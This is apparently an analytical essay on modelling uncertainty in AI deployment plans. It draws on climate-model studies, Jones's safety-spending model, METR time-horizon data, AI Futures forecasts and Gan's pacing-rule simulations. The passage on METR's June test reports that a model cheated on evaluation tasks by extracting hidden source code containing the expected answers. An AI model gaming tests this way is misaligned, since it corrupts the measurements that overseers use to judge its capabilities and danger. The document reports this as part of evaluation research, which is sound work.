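Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues (2018) came closest to testing a committed plan in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*. They kept climate policy at a baseline with very few restrictions on emissions and examined how the rest of the century might turn out, given uncertainty about population growth, the sensitivity of the climate, and growth in productivity (how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital). They used six integrated assessment models, including DICE, and a million draws.

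Running the larger models a million times would have taken too long, so each team ran its model on a grid of 125 combinations of the three quantities. The researchers then fitted a simple formula to the results and applied it to the million draws.

The averages across the six models for the year 2100 show how differently the same uncertainty affects different outcomes.

| Outcome in 2100 | Median | 99th percentile | Ratio |
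|---|---|---|---|
| World output (trillion 2005 dollars) | 424 | 2,981 | 7.0 |
| Carbon dioxide emissions (billion tons a year) | 94 | 383 | 4.1 |
| Warming since 1900 (°C) | 3.8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |

Productivity growth was the main source of the spread in results. Gillingham and colleagues widened the distribution of one unknown at a time by half and measured how much wider the results became. Each 1 percent increase in the spread of productivity growth widened the spread of output by 1.44 percent, climate damage by 1.60 percent and temperature by 0.57 percent. The same increase for climate sensitivity had a moderate effect on the spread of temperature, widening it by 0.39 percent, and little effect on anything else. Population growth had little effect except on population size.

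Productivity growth dominates because it compounds for 90 years. Gillingham and colleagues add that it was also the least carefully studied of the three. AI capability growth compounds too, and much faster, which makes it a natural candidate for the main source of spread in a deployment model. This is only an analogy, and the effect would be weaker under a hazard formula in which danger rose slowly with capability, much as the effect of productivity growth is weaker on temperature than on output.

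Correlations mattered little in this case. When Gillingham and colleagues made population and productivity growth always move together in DICE, the spread of temperatures in 2100 increased by only 9 percent. A correlation of 25 percent increased it by about 2 percent. Population growth has so little effect on temperature that its correlation with anything else can't have much effect either. In a deployment model where capability growth and safety productivity both have large effects, the correlation between them would matter more.

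The choice among the six models also had a modest effect on most results. The standard deviation of the models' average warming was about a quarter of the total standard deviation. The ratio was 80 percent for the social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by one more ton of emissions. The median social cost was $2 a ton in one model and $18 in another, largely because they used different damage formulas. Models with similar warming projections can therefore imply different carbon taxes.

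The fitted formulas introduced errors, mostly in the extreme cases. The grid of model runs covered productivity growth only up to the 83rd percentile, so the researchers had to extrapolate beyond it. A check with DICE showed that the formula overestimated warming at very high growth rates because it missed the point at which the world runs out of fossil fuel. In another check, against a million runs of the full FUND model, average errors were 0.3 percent in the means and 1.2 percent in the standard deviations for everything except climate damage, where they were 7 and 44 percent. In the three-stage deployment example, most of the danger came from the fastest growth rate, so a shortcut that works well for typical draws could be badly wrong about the result that matters most.

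This study keeps climate policy the same in every draw, but some of its models include investors who look ahead and may plan as though they knew how fast productivity would grow. Similarly, a model of AI deployment might combine a fixed release schedule with companies that choose how much to invest in chips after seeing the draw's growth rate. Investment would then be re-optimised in each draw, even though the schedule was fixed.

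### How much to spend on AI safety

A clear example of re-optimising in AI economics is *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). Jones imagines a society that expects a single danger of extinction from AI some years from now. Until then, it can spend part of its income each year on reducing the danger. Spending more leaves people with less to consume today but makes them more likely to survive.

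Five quantities in the model are uncertain. Jones gives each a baseline value and a uniform distribution, meaning that every value in the range is equally likely.

| Unknown | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without any spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could remove | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Effectiveness of spending | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of a person's remaining life, in years of average consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
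| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Effectiveness here means the fraction of the removable risk that society would eliminate by spending one year's GDP. At the baseline values, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Jones then solved for the best level in each of 10 million draws. It averaged 8.1 percent and was zero in a third of the draws. Jones's March 2025 revision has the same ranges and the same 15.8 percent figure.

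The 8.1 percent is an average of many different budgets, each chosen by a society that knew all five quantities, so it isn't a recommended budget. Jones plots the distribution of what these societies would spend, which doesn't show how likely any society is to survive if it commits to 8 percent.

Jones's formula for risk can answer that question too. If society spends a share s of GDP for T years, the remaining risk is

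remaining risk = initial risk × [1 − m + m × (1 − effectiveness)^(s × T)]

where m is the share of the risk that spending could remove. The next table uses this formula, with everything except effectiveness at its baseline value. The calculations are not in Jones's paper.

| Effectiveness | Best spending if effectiveness is known | Risk left at that level | Risk left if spending is fixed at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
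| 0.2 | 7.2% | 0.93% | 0.92% |
| 0.5 | 15.8% | 0.67% | 0.79% |
| 0.9 | 10.5% | 0.54% | 0.58% |

The last column gives a small outcome distribution for a committed plan. The column for best spending is harder to interpret, because the best amount first rises with effectiveness and then falls. Spending has little point when it does little, and a modest amount is enough when it does a great deal. We can therefore infer little about how safe a society would be from the fact that it would choose to spend about 10 percent.

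If all five unknowns vary over Jones's ranges, a fixed budget of 8 percent leaves an average risk of about 0.76 percent, compared with 1 percent if society spends nothing. In the worst draws, the initial risk is close to 2 percent and spending can remove hardly any of it. Society also spends the full 8 percent in draws where it would have spent nothing if fully informed.

Under Jones's equations, the single level of spending that does best on average over the same ranges is about 10.6 percent. The average of the re-solved budgets is 8.1 percent, so someone who used that average as a plan would spend about a quarter too little by the model's standard.

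All these spending levels depend on an apparent mistake in the model, whose equations seem to count the cost of one year's spending but the benefit of ten years' spending. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and, at the baseline values, lowers the risk of extinction by a third of a percentage point. Jones values a life at about 122 years of consumption after allowing for ageing and discounting over the ten years, so the reduction is worth only about 0.4 years of GDP.

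If the cost is counted in every year, the best level of spending is zero at Jones's baseline values, which include an initial risk of 1 percent. Spending becomes worthwhile only when the initial risk is above about 2.4 percent, and the best level is 15.8 percent of GDP when the risk is 10 percent. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates of the risk were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, so someone who accepts those estimates could still support a large budget.

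The correction also makes the average of the re-solved budgets too high, where before it was too low. Over Jones's ranges, the best budget to commit to becomes zero, but the average stays above zero because some draws still justify spending. The results for a fixed budget of 8 percent don't change, because they use only the risk formula, which doesn't involve the value of a human life.

### Which unknowns would change the decision

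Re-optimising is still a good way to find out what a decision depends on. Jones varied one quantity at a time. Halving either the value of life or the initial risk lowered the best spending from 15.8 to 8.3 percent of GDP, while moving the danger from ten years away to five raised it only to 16.9 percent. In his model, it was still best to spend something after each of these changes.

He also found that the best level of spending would fall to zero if the initial risk were cut to 0.1 percent, or if either the removable share or the effectiveness of spending were five times smaller. A government using this model would therefore learn more from research into whether safety spending works than from a more exact date for the danger. The cost problem changes these thresholds, but the same exercise would work with corrected equations.

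The unknown that matters most to a decision may not be the one that causes most of the spread in outcomes. In Jones's model, the best level of spending depends on how much risk spending can remove, not on the risk that would remain regardless. Suppose the initial risk is 0.5 percent in one world and spending could remove all of it, while in another the risk is 2 percent and spending could remove a quarter. The removable risk is 0.5 percent in both, so with the other values at baseline, the best spending is 15.8 percent of GDP in both. At that level, the remaining risk is about 0.17 percent in the first world and 1.67 percent in the second.

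For a developer comparing two release schedules, danger from a competitor's models might account for much of the spread in outcomes. But if that danger is equally large under both schedules, it gives no reason to prefer either. A study like Gillingham and colleagues', which follows one policy and measures the spread, can't identify which unknowns affect the choice. To do that, an analyst has to compare at least two plans on the same draws or re-optimise the plan for each draw.

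An analyst who changes one unknown at a time can miss how the unknowns interact. Cai describes research in which greater risk aversion raised the social cost of carbon if people were reluctant to shift consumption over time, and lowered it if they were willing to. Varying only risk aversion would have revealed just one of these effects. Cai recommends testing many combinations, using a small, well-chosen set if a full grid would take too long.

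Even a thorough search of this kind gives a range of answers instead of a single plan. A policymaker willing to assign probabilities to the unknowns can look for the best committed plan, as Cai suggests. Without probabilities, the policymaker can choose the plan whose worst result is least bad, or the one with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a plan does in a given case than the best plan for that case. Calculating regret requires re-optimising for every case, but the policymaker still ends up with one plan to follow.

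## What measurements and forecasts say about the spread of capability growth

The three-stage example used invented doubling times. An analyst testing a real plan would want to estimate them from data, usually METR's time horizon measurements. METR gives AI models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured in that person's working time, that the model completes successfully half the time. In January 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. One of the method's main developers, writing for METR (2026), warns that the time horizon is not how long a model can work on its own, and that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

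### The choice of starting year

The measured growth rate depends heavily on how far back the analyst looks. In January, METR (2026) published doubling times for three periods. The growth factors in the table are calculated from these doubling times.

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 13-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 48-fold |
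| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 300-fold |

The confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, or growth of 4.8-fold to 10.6-fold a year. The estimates for the other two periods fall outside that interval. METR calculates its intervals by resampling the tasks and the models' attempts at them, so they include uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not from the choice of period. An analyst who assumed the interval covered all the uncertainty would give very little probability to the rate METR measured from 2024 on.

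If growth did speed up in 2024, the recent rate is the best guide for a plan that starts now. But that rate is estimated from few models, and the faster growth may not last. The estimate also depends on which tasks are used. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, because the estimates for old models went down and the estimates for recent models went up. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

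Equal multiples of the time a task takes people may also not be equal increases in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons without assuming that they are. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

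This may explain part of the fast growth since 2024. GPT-4o, released that year, had a horizon of only five or six minutes, so later models still had the easy stretch ahead of them. But growth stayed fast afterwards. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling about every 113 days. That is a rough figure from two models, but it is faster than the rate since 2023.

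The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts, for tasks that few people had tried and for tasks whose human times METR had to guess, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not affect the growth rate. METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could affect the growth rate, but this possible bias remains untested.

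An error in the capability level still matters for a deployment plan. In the three-stage example, the hazard is proportional to capability, so if capability doubled every six months and the system started out 2.3 times as capable as the developer believed, the probability of catastrophe would be 10 percent instead of 4.5 percent.

### Turning the estimates into a distribution

An analyst could combine METR's three doubling times by giving each a probability, such as 25% for 196 days, 50% for 131 days and 25% for 89 days. Median growth over two years would then be 48-fold, but mean growth would be about 103-fold, with almost three quarters of the mean coming from the 89-day case. The mean therefore depends mostly on the probability given to this case, which reflects the period since 2024, and that probability is a judgement.

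An analyst who tries to be neutral still has to make a judgement. Treating every doubling time between 89 and 196 days as equally likely gives a probability of about 31 percent that there will be more than three doublings a year. Treating every growth rate in the same range as equally likely, measured in doublings per year, gives about 50 percent. Both distributions seem neutral, and METR's data give no basis for choosing between them.

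For a plan lasting several years, the analyst should probably draw the starting level and the growth rate separately, since the evidence on them differs in quality. The draws need to be correlated if the same error affects both, as it would if METR overrated only the newest models.

### The top of the scale

METR's tasks are becoming too easy for the best models. Its January set had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. With so few long tasks, small decisions about the analysis can have large effects on the results. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a statistical mistake lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those of older models less.

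A much larger problem came up in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated in more of its attempts than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon is 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40 hours) if METR counts these attempts as failures, 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) if it leaves them out, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. The second interval is so wide because leaving out these attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

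The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. Even at 89 days per doubling, the choice of scoring rule accounts for about 13 months of progress. A developer with a gate at 40 hours, for example, could have opened it or kept it shut on the same test results, depending on the rule.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

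A model's horizon depends heavily on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times as long as METR's on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check, and a third to a half as long as METR's on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. On these estimates, a model with a 10-hour horizon on METR's tasks could have a horizon of 200 hours on easily checked software tasks and four hours on ordinary company work.

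It is less clear whether the growth rates differ too. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they do, using internal figures from OpenAI and Google. From June to October 2026, the length of real research task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Redwood, by contrast, did not think the gap between company tasks and METR's tasks was growing quickly. Four months is a short time to measure a trend, and Naam used little data from Anthropic because it had released less detail than OpenAI. Still, a developer planning to let AI do ordinary office work would have reason to give slow growth more weight than they would based on METR's chart alone.

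### Other measures of progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the best current score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. The index has tended to gain points each year, while the time horizon has tended to double, and neither scale is more correct. The AI Futures Project also notes that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. A year of progress can therefore be described as 15 points, a tenfold rise in revenue or a seven- to seventeen-fold rise in time horizon.

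A change of pace is easier to see in an index that grows in a straight line. METR found one when four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated a speed-up of about 2 times and thought anything from 1.3 to 3 was possible. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

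Suppose capability had been doubling every six months, and that the number of doublings rises in line with the index. Capability would grow 16-fold in two years at the old pace and 256-fold at twice that pace. At 1.3 and 3 times the old pace, the ends of METR's range, it would grow 37-fold and 4,096-fold. Over a two-year plan, uncertainty about a single year's acceleration at one company therefore produces a wider range of outcomes than the difference between METR's slowest and fastest historical trends.

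METR gives two reasons to treat the estimate with caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7; METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

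### What the AI Futures model samples

Forecasters can include evidence that a fitted trend leaves out, such as the effect of AI on AI research. The AI Futures Project's simulation predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. The original version estimated the date from METR's time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two other ways to estimate it, one based on company revenue and one on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

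The uplift method has a simple version with three inputs. It assumes that uplift minus one, the part of the speed-up due to AI, doubles at a constant rate. The time until the automated coder arrives is then

time = doubling time × log₂[(uplift of an automated coder − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Reaching 20 would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. But he treats 1.04 as a rough lower bound for today's uplift, since a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. Starting from 1.04 would take almost nine doublings and move the date to 2030. Surveys of Anthropic's employees imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the May 2028 date forward to late 2027.

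The full simulation draws its parameters from distributions. These parameters include the present uplift, its doubling time and how fast AI improves at "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. The simulation uses time series for trends in computing power and human labour. Brendan Halstead described these series as rough and noted that nobody had updated them since December 2025, although he had since come to expect more investment. The model assumes that progress in training data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, and it leaves out the use of AI to design better chips.

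The forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible. If a deployment plan slows development, for instance by limiting compute, an analyst can't test it with the forecast growth rates as they stand, because the plan would change them.

In August, the three forecasters adjusted the model's results by their own judgement and gave these dates for the automated coder.

| Forecaster | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
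|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

Their early dates were within five months of each other, but their late dates differed by 40 years. The early dates matter more for a two-year release plan. All three gave at least a 10 percent chance that the automated coder would arrive within the first year of a plan that began in August.

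The forecasters' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be, because they share a model and discuss it with each other. Kokotajlo found it reassuring that the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods all gave him similar dates. But he chose the inputs to all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously leaned towards answers they already believed.

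### When the equations decide the date

An analyst can sample every input widely and still get a narrow range of dates if the equations turn very different inputs into similar dates. In 2025 a critic who writes as titotal made this criticism of the model behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast progress, arguing that the model's equations shaped the result more than its data did.

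The problem with assuming that each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before is that uncertainty about the target or about today's capability then hardly changes the forecast date. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take 29.3 months and twenty take 39.5, compared with 45 and 90 months if the doubling time were constant. Raising the target about a thousandfold, from ten doublings to twenty, therefore delays the forecast date by only ten months. Even an infinite number of doublings would take only 45 months, so the forecast has any target, however high, being reached before then.

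Eli Lifland, the lead author of the forecasting updates, had not fully trusted the model either. It put a superhuman coder in December 2028, while his own median was 2030, and in August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. By then the group had replaced the model. The new one, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, largely because it predicted less help from AI before that point.

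The replacement was still sensitive to the same assumption. One user who set the December 2025 version to plain exponential growth in the time horizon got a forecast of no automated coder until 2042. Lifland and colleagues say this sensitivity is one reason they now prefer the uplift method, which also allows for acceleration but depends on it much less.

### How the forecasts moved in 2026

At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028. Kokotajlo shortened his assumed doubling time for the time horizon from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027.

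METR's report on Anthropic then caused a larger change in the forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to mean that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent. All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", which could replace a company's whole human research staff, in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

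One of their methods kept the August model and discarded every draw that did not match the new speed-up, which is a standard way to update a simulation. It gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, while simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. But if only 4 percent of draws had a speed-up of at least 1.7, fewer than 400 out of 10,000 would pass the filter, all from the edge of the original distribution. The forecast then depends on the part of the model that its authors had least reason to examine. When they also required a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later again.

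Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 4 percent chance happen about one time in 25, so a single miss doesn't prove the distribution was too narrow. It could also mean that METR's estimate is too high or that the equations are wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in the model and reached no firm conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi accepts the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also thinks that people who changed their minds over METR's report should have done so months earlier.

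### Whether the feedback sustains itself

A speed-up of 1.7 could be a lasting but one-off gain, or the beginning of growth that keeps accelerating. In a common type of model, software efficiency S grows at the rate

growth rate of S = research effort / S^β

where β measures how much harder further improvements become. Suppose AI raises research effort in proportion to S^a. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(a − β). If a is greater than β, each improvement adds more to research effort than it adds to the difficulty of the next one, and growth accelerates even if the company adds no people or chips. If a is smaller than β, growth slows down unless the company keeps adding them.

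METR estimated how much faster Anthropic is progressing now, but we can't tell from this estimate whether a exceeds β, because that depends on how research effort responds to the next improvement. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, and they were also adding compute during the period, so the data reflect several causes. METR saw no sign of an obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind several times during the study.

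An analyst can include both possibilities by drawing a and β from overlapping distributions. In some draws, capability will then accelerate without limit, so the average capability may become infinite or depend entirely on where the simulation stops. The median is still usable, as is the probability of passing a given capability level by a given date.

### From growth to danger

The three-stage example assumed a constant doubling time within each draw. This is a poor assumption, because the evidence from METR and Anthropic suggests that the trend can change within a year or two. Suppose capability doubles every six months in the first year, and the doubling time may then change. The table shows what happens under the original plan, with full release in the third year.

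| Doubling time after the first year | Probability | Capability after one year | Capability after two years | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1/4 | 4 | 8 | 1.7% |
| 6 months | 1/2 | 4 | 16 | 4.5% |
| 3 months | 1/4 | 4 | 64 | 34.7% |

The average probability of catastrophe is 11.3 percent, compared with 4.5 percent if the trend never changes. A gate at the end of the first year cannot distinguish the cases, because capability is 4 in all of them. A gate a year later could still catch the fast case before full release. A simulation that gives each draw one growth rate for the whole plan will tend to overstate the value of early tests, because the growth rate a developer measures in the first year then holds for the rest of the plan.

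Nobody has measured whether fast growth goes with a higher hazard at a given level of capability, so the analyst also has to make an assumption about this correlation. Fast growth could raise the hazard because it leaves researchers less time to study each model before the next one arrives. METR's November results also suggest a higher hazard if safety research depends more on judgement than capability research does, because AI would then speed up capability research more. But the AI that accelerates capability research can also work on safety, and a company might learn from it how to make later models less dangerous.

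In the three-stage plan, the average probability of catastrophe depends on how growth and hazard are related. Suppose the doubling times are still 12, 6 and 4 months, and the hazard is half its standard value with probability 1/4, standard with probability 1/2 and one and a half times standard with probability 1/4. If growth and hazard are independent, the average probability of catastrophe is 8.3 percent. It is 10.7 percent if the highest hazard always comes with the fastest growth, and 5.7 percent if the highest hazard always comes with the slowest growth.

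Neither choice helps much without a way to convert a benchmark score into a hazard, and no one has measured that conversion. If hazard rose in proportion to METR's time horizon, two years of growth would multiply the hazard by 300 at the fastest historical rate and by 13 at the slowest. If it rose in proportion to the square root of the horizon, the multiples would be 17 and 3.6. With the same growth rates, the fast case would therefore be 23 times as dangerous as the slow one under the first assumption and about five times as dangerous under the second.

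The right conversion probably differs by danger. An attacker can easily check whether a break-in has worked, so the long horizons that Redwood found on easily checked software may be the better guide to the danger of hacking. The danger of an AI running a research programme without human help may depend more on the judgement that METR's newer tasks are meant to measure. An analyst who uses one capability number for both dangers would predict that they arrive at the same time.

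METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how evaluators currently deal with the problem. METR did not rely on the model's time horizon because it could be 11 hours or over 270. It concluded that the model would not allow fully automated AI research, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to judge one model, but an assessment that depends on the trend will be least reliable when growth departs from it.

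## Simulations that hold an AI pacing rule fixed

Gan's paper on risk ceilings comes closest to testing committed plans for AI. He writes six rules for a leading AI company, fixes their details in advance, and simulates the development of very strong AI under different assumptions about how productive safety research is. The rules limit what the company does with its compute, so they pace development rather than widen access to a finished system. Gan also varies safety productivity far more than capability growth. Even so, the results show how a rule performs when a company has to keep to it in a world its designers didn't expect.

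Four of the rules follow proposals that the AI Futures Project made in August 2026. A government could set minimum shares of compute, restrict AI research to older models, pause work on stronger models and require the company to use all its compute to serve customers in the meantime, or cap the danger at, for example, 1 percent existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. The AI Futures Project thinks the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan therefore sets the rules so that they delay each level of capability by at most 12 months if safety research is as productive as he expects.

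### Capability, safety knowledge and hazard

The model covers what the AI Futures Project calls the takeoff period. It begins when AI can fully automate software engineering, where capability F is 0, and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task, where F is 1. With Gan's numbers filled in, the three main equations are

speed of capability growth = constant × 10^F × √(compute used for capability research)

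monthly gain in safety knowledge = a × 0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(safety research's share of compute / 5%)]

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of capability growth) × e^(−S)

Here S is the safety knowledge built up so far and a is safety productivity, which equals 1 in Gan's central case. State hazard and step hazard both rise with F.

At full speed, meaning without regulation, half of the compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers. Total compute doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so four times as much compute only doubles it, but the strongest AI also makes research ten times as fast as the first AI did. As a result, research speeds up 28-fold over the takeoff period, and the company covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, when three quarters of the danger also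 occurs.

In the central case, a month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Extra compute has diminishing returns, so a company that put everything into safety research would learn only 2.7 times as fast.

Three of the inputs are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project: the 18 months that full speed takes, the 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, and the 40 percent that Gan uses to set the central safety productivity. Gan chose most of the other inputs himself and assumes that the danger ends when F reaches 1. The differences between rules are therefore more informative than the percentages.

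### The six rules

The table shows how each rule changes the 75 percent probability of catastrophe, in percentage points. Gan added the safety floor and the pause with safety research to the AI Futures Project's four proposals.

| Rule | Setting | Change at the central productivity | Change if safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 25% of compute for safety research, 7.7% for capability research, the rest for customers | −58.6 | +5.4 |
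| Pause with safety research | 12 months from month 1.5, with research compute moved to safety | −54.8 | −4.9 |
| Safety floor | Compute moves from customers to safety research, with no delay | −29.1 | 0 |
| Pause with all compute for customers | 12 months from month 10 | −12.3 | −3.6 |
| Risk ceiling | Hazard of at most 0.0492 a month, shared by three companies | −10.5 | Development never finishes |
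| Lag on research models | Capability research uses 21-month-old models | −6.8 | +16.8 |

The hazard ceiling reduces danger so little because the company slows down only once its models are already dangerous. At full speed, the hazard stays below the ceiling until month 13, so the company does no extra safety research before then. After that, it may spend many months at the maximum hazard. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would give a 77 percent probability of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed.

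Under the compute floors, the company puts a quarter of its compute into safety research from the first day and takes 30 months to finish instead of 18. By Gan's equations, it ends with 4.2 units of safety knowledge, compared with 1.55 at full speed. The final model's state hazard is then about one-fourteenth of what it would be at full speed.

### Why fixed compute shares give fixed dates

The equation for capability growth includes research compute and the strength of the models doing the research, but not safety knowledge or safety productivity. So if two worlds differ only in safety productivity, and a company in each follows the same fixed shares of compute, both worlds reach every level of capability on the same date, and only the danger differs. They start with the same capability and research compute, so capability grows equally fast in the first month and is still equal at the start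 of the second. The same is true of every later month. A lag on research models doesn't change this, because the older models are also the same in both worlds.

A ceiling breaks this chain, because the company has to respond to a hazard that depends on safety knowledge. Once the ceiling applies, the company's speed is

speed of capability growth = (ceiling × e^S − state hazard) / step hazard

With less safety knowledge, the company has to go more slowly. If state hazard alone reaches the ceiling, the company has to stop until it has learned more, and if safety research achieves nothing, it stops permanently. The delay caused by the ceiling therefore grows quickly as safety productivity falls.

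Gan also calculates when no rule could satisfy both the ceiling and the 12-month limit on delay. Without safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. At the central productivity, with all compute devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. If productivity is below 57 percent of the central value, the reduction would take more than 30 months even at full compute.

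### When safety research achieves nothing

The case in which safety research is useless isolates the effect of timing. The compute floors make the company spend longer at every level of capability, which adds state hazard. With no safety knowledge to offset that hazard, the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points.

The lag does more harm because it slows research most when progress has recently been fastest. This slowdown comes near the end, so the company spends the extra months with its most dangerous models, and the probability rises by 16.8 percentage points.

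A 12-month pause at the very start lowers the probability by 4.7 percentage points, even though the company learns nothing from it. The company's compute quadruples during the pause, so when it resumes, it can do research twice as fast as it could have a year earlier, and it finishes only 5.2 months late. The extra time with the weak first model adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but spending less time with the stronger models removes 0.201.

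This benefit depends on when the pause begins, because a more dangerous model already exists during a later pause. A 12-month pause stops helping if it starts after month 12.8, and one that starts in month 15 raises the probability by 7.7 percentage points. The benefit also depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If rapid jumps in capability are disproportionately dangerous, catching up quickly after the pause could make it harmful. The AI Futures Project has a similar worry about an international agreement that leaves compute idle and then ends.

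### What a draw of low productivity means

Those results also depend on what else changes when safety productivity changes. Gan's 75 percent is the danger posed by a company that does some safety research. If that research works less well than he assumed, either the total danger is higher than 75 percent or the models were less dangerous to begin with.

Gan calculates results with both fixed and rescaled hazards. With fixed hazards, the models stay as dangerous as before and the research removes less of the danger. With rescaled hazards, he reduces the models' danger until the probability of catastrophe at full speed is again 75 percent. The table of six rules uses rescaled hazards. With rescaled hazards, the ceiling causes a delay of 25 months at half the central productivity and 52 months at a quarter of it. With fixed hazards, these delays are 33 and 76 months.

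The choice can change whether the ceiling helps.

| Safety productivity | Full speed, rescaled hazards | Ceiling, rescaled hazards | Full speed, fixed hazards | Ceiling, fixed hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central value | 75.0% | 64.5% | 75.0% | 64.5% |
| Half | 75.0% | 81.6% | 93.5% | 88.1% |
| A quarter | 75.0% | 95.1% | 97.9% | 98.6% |

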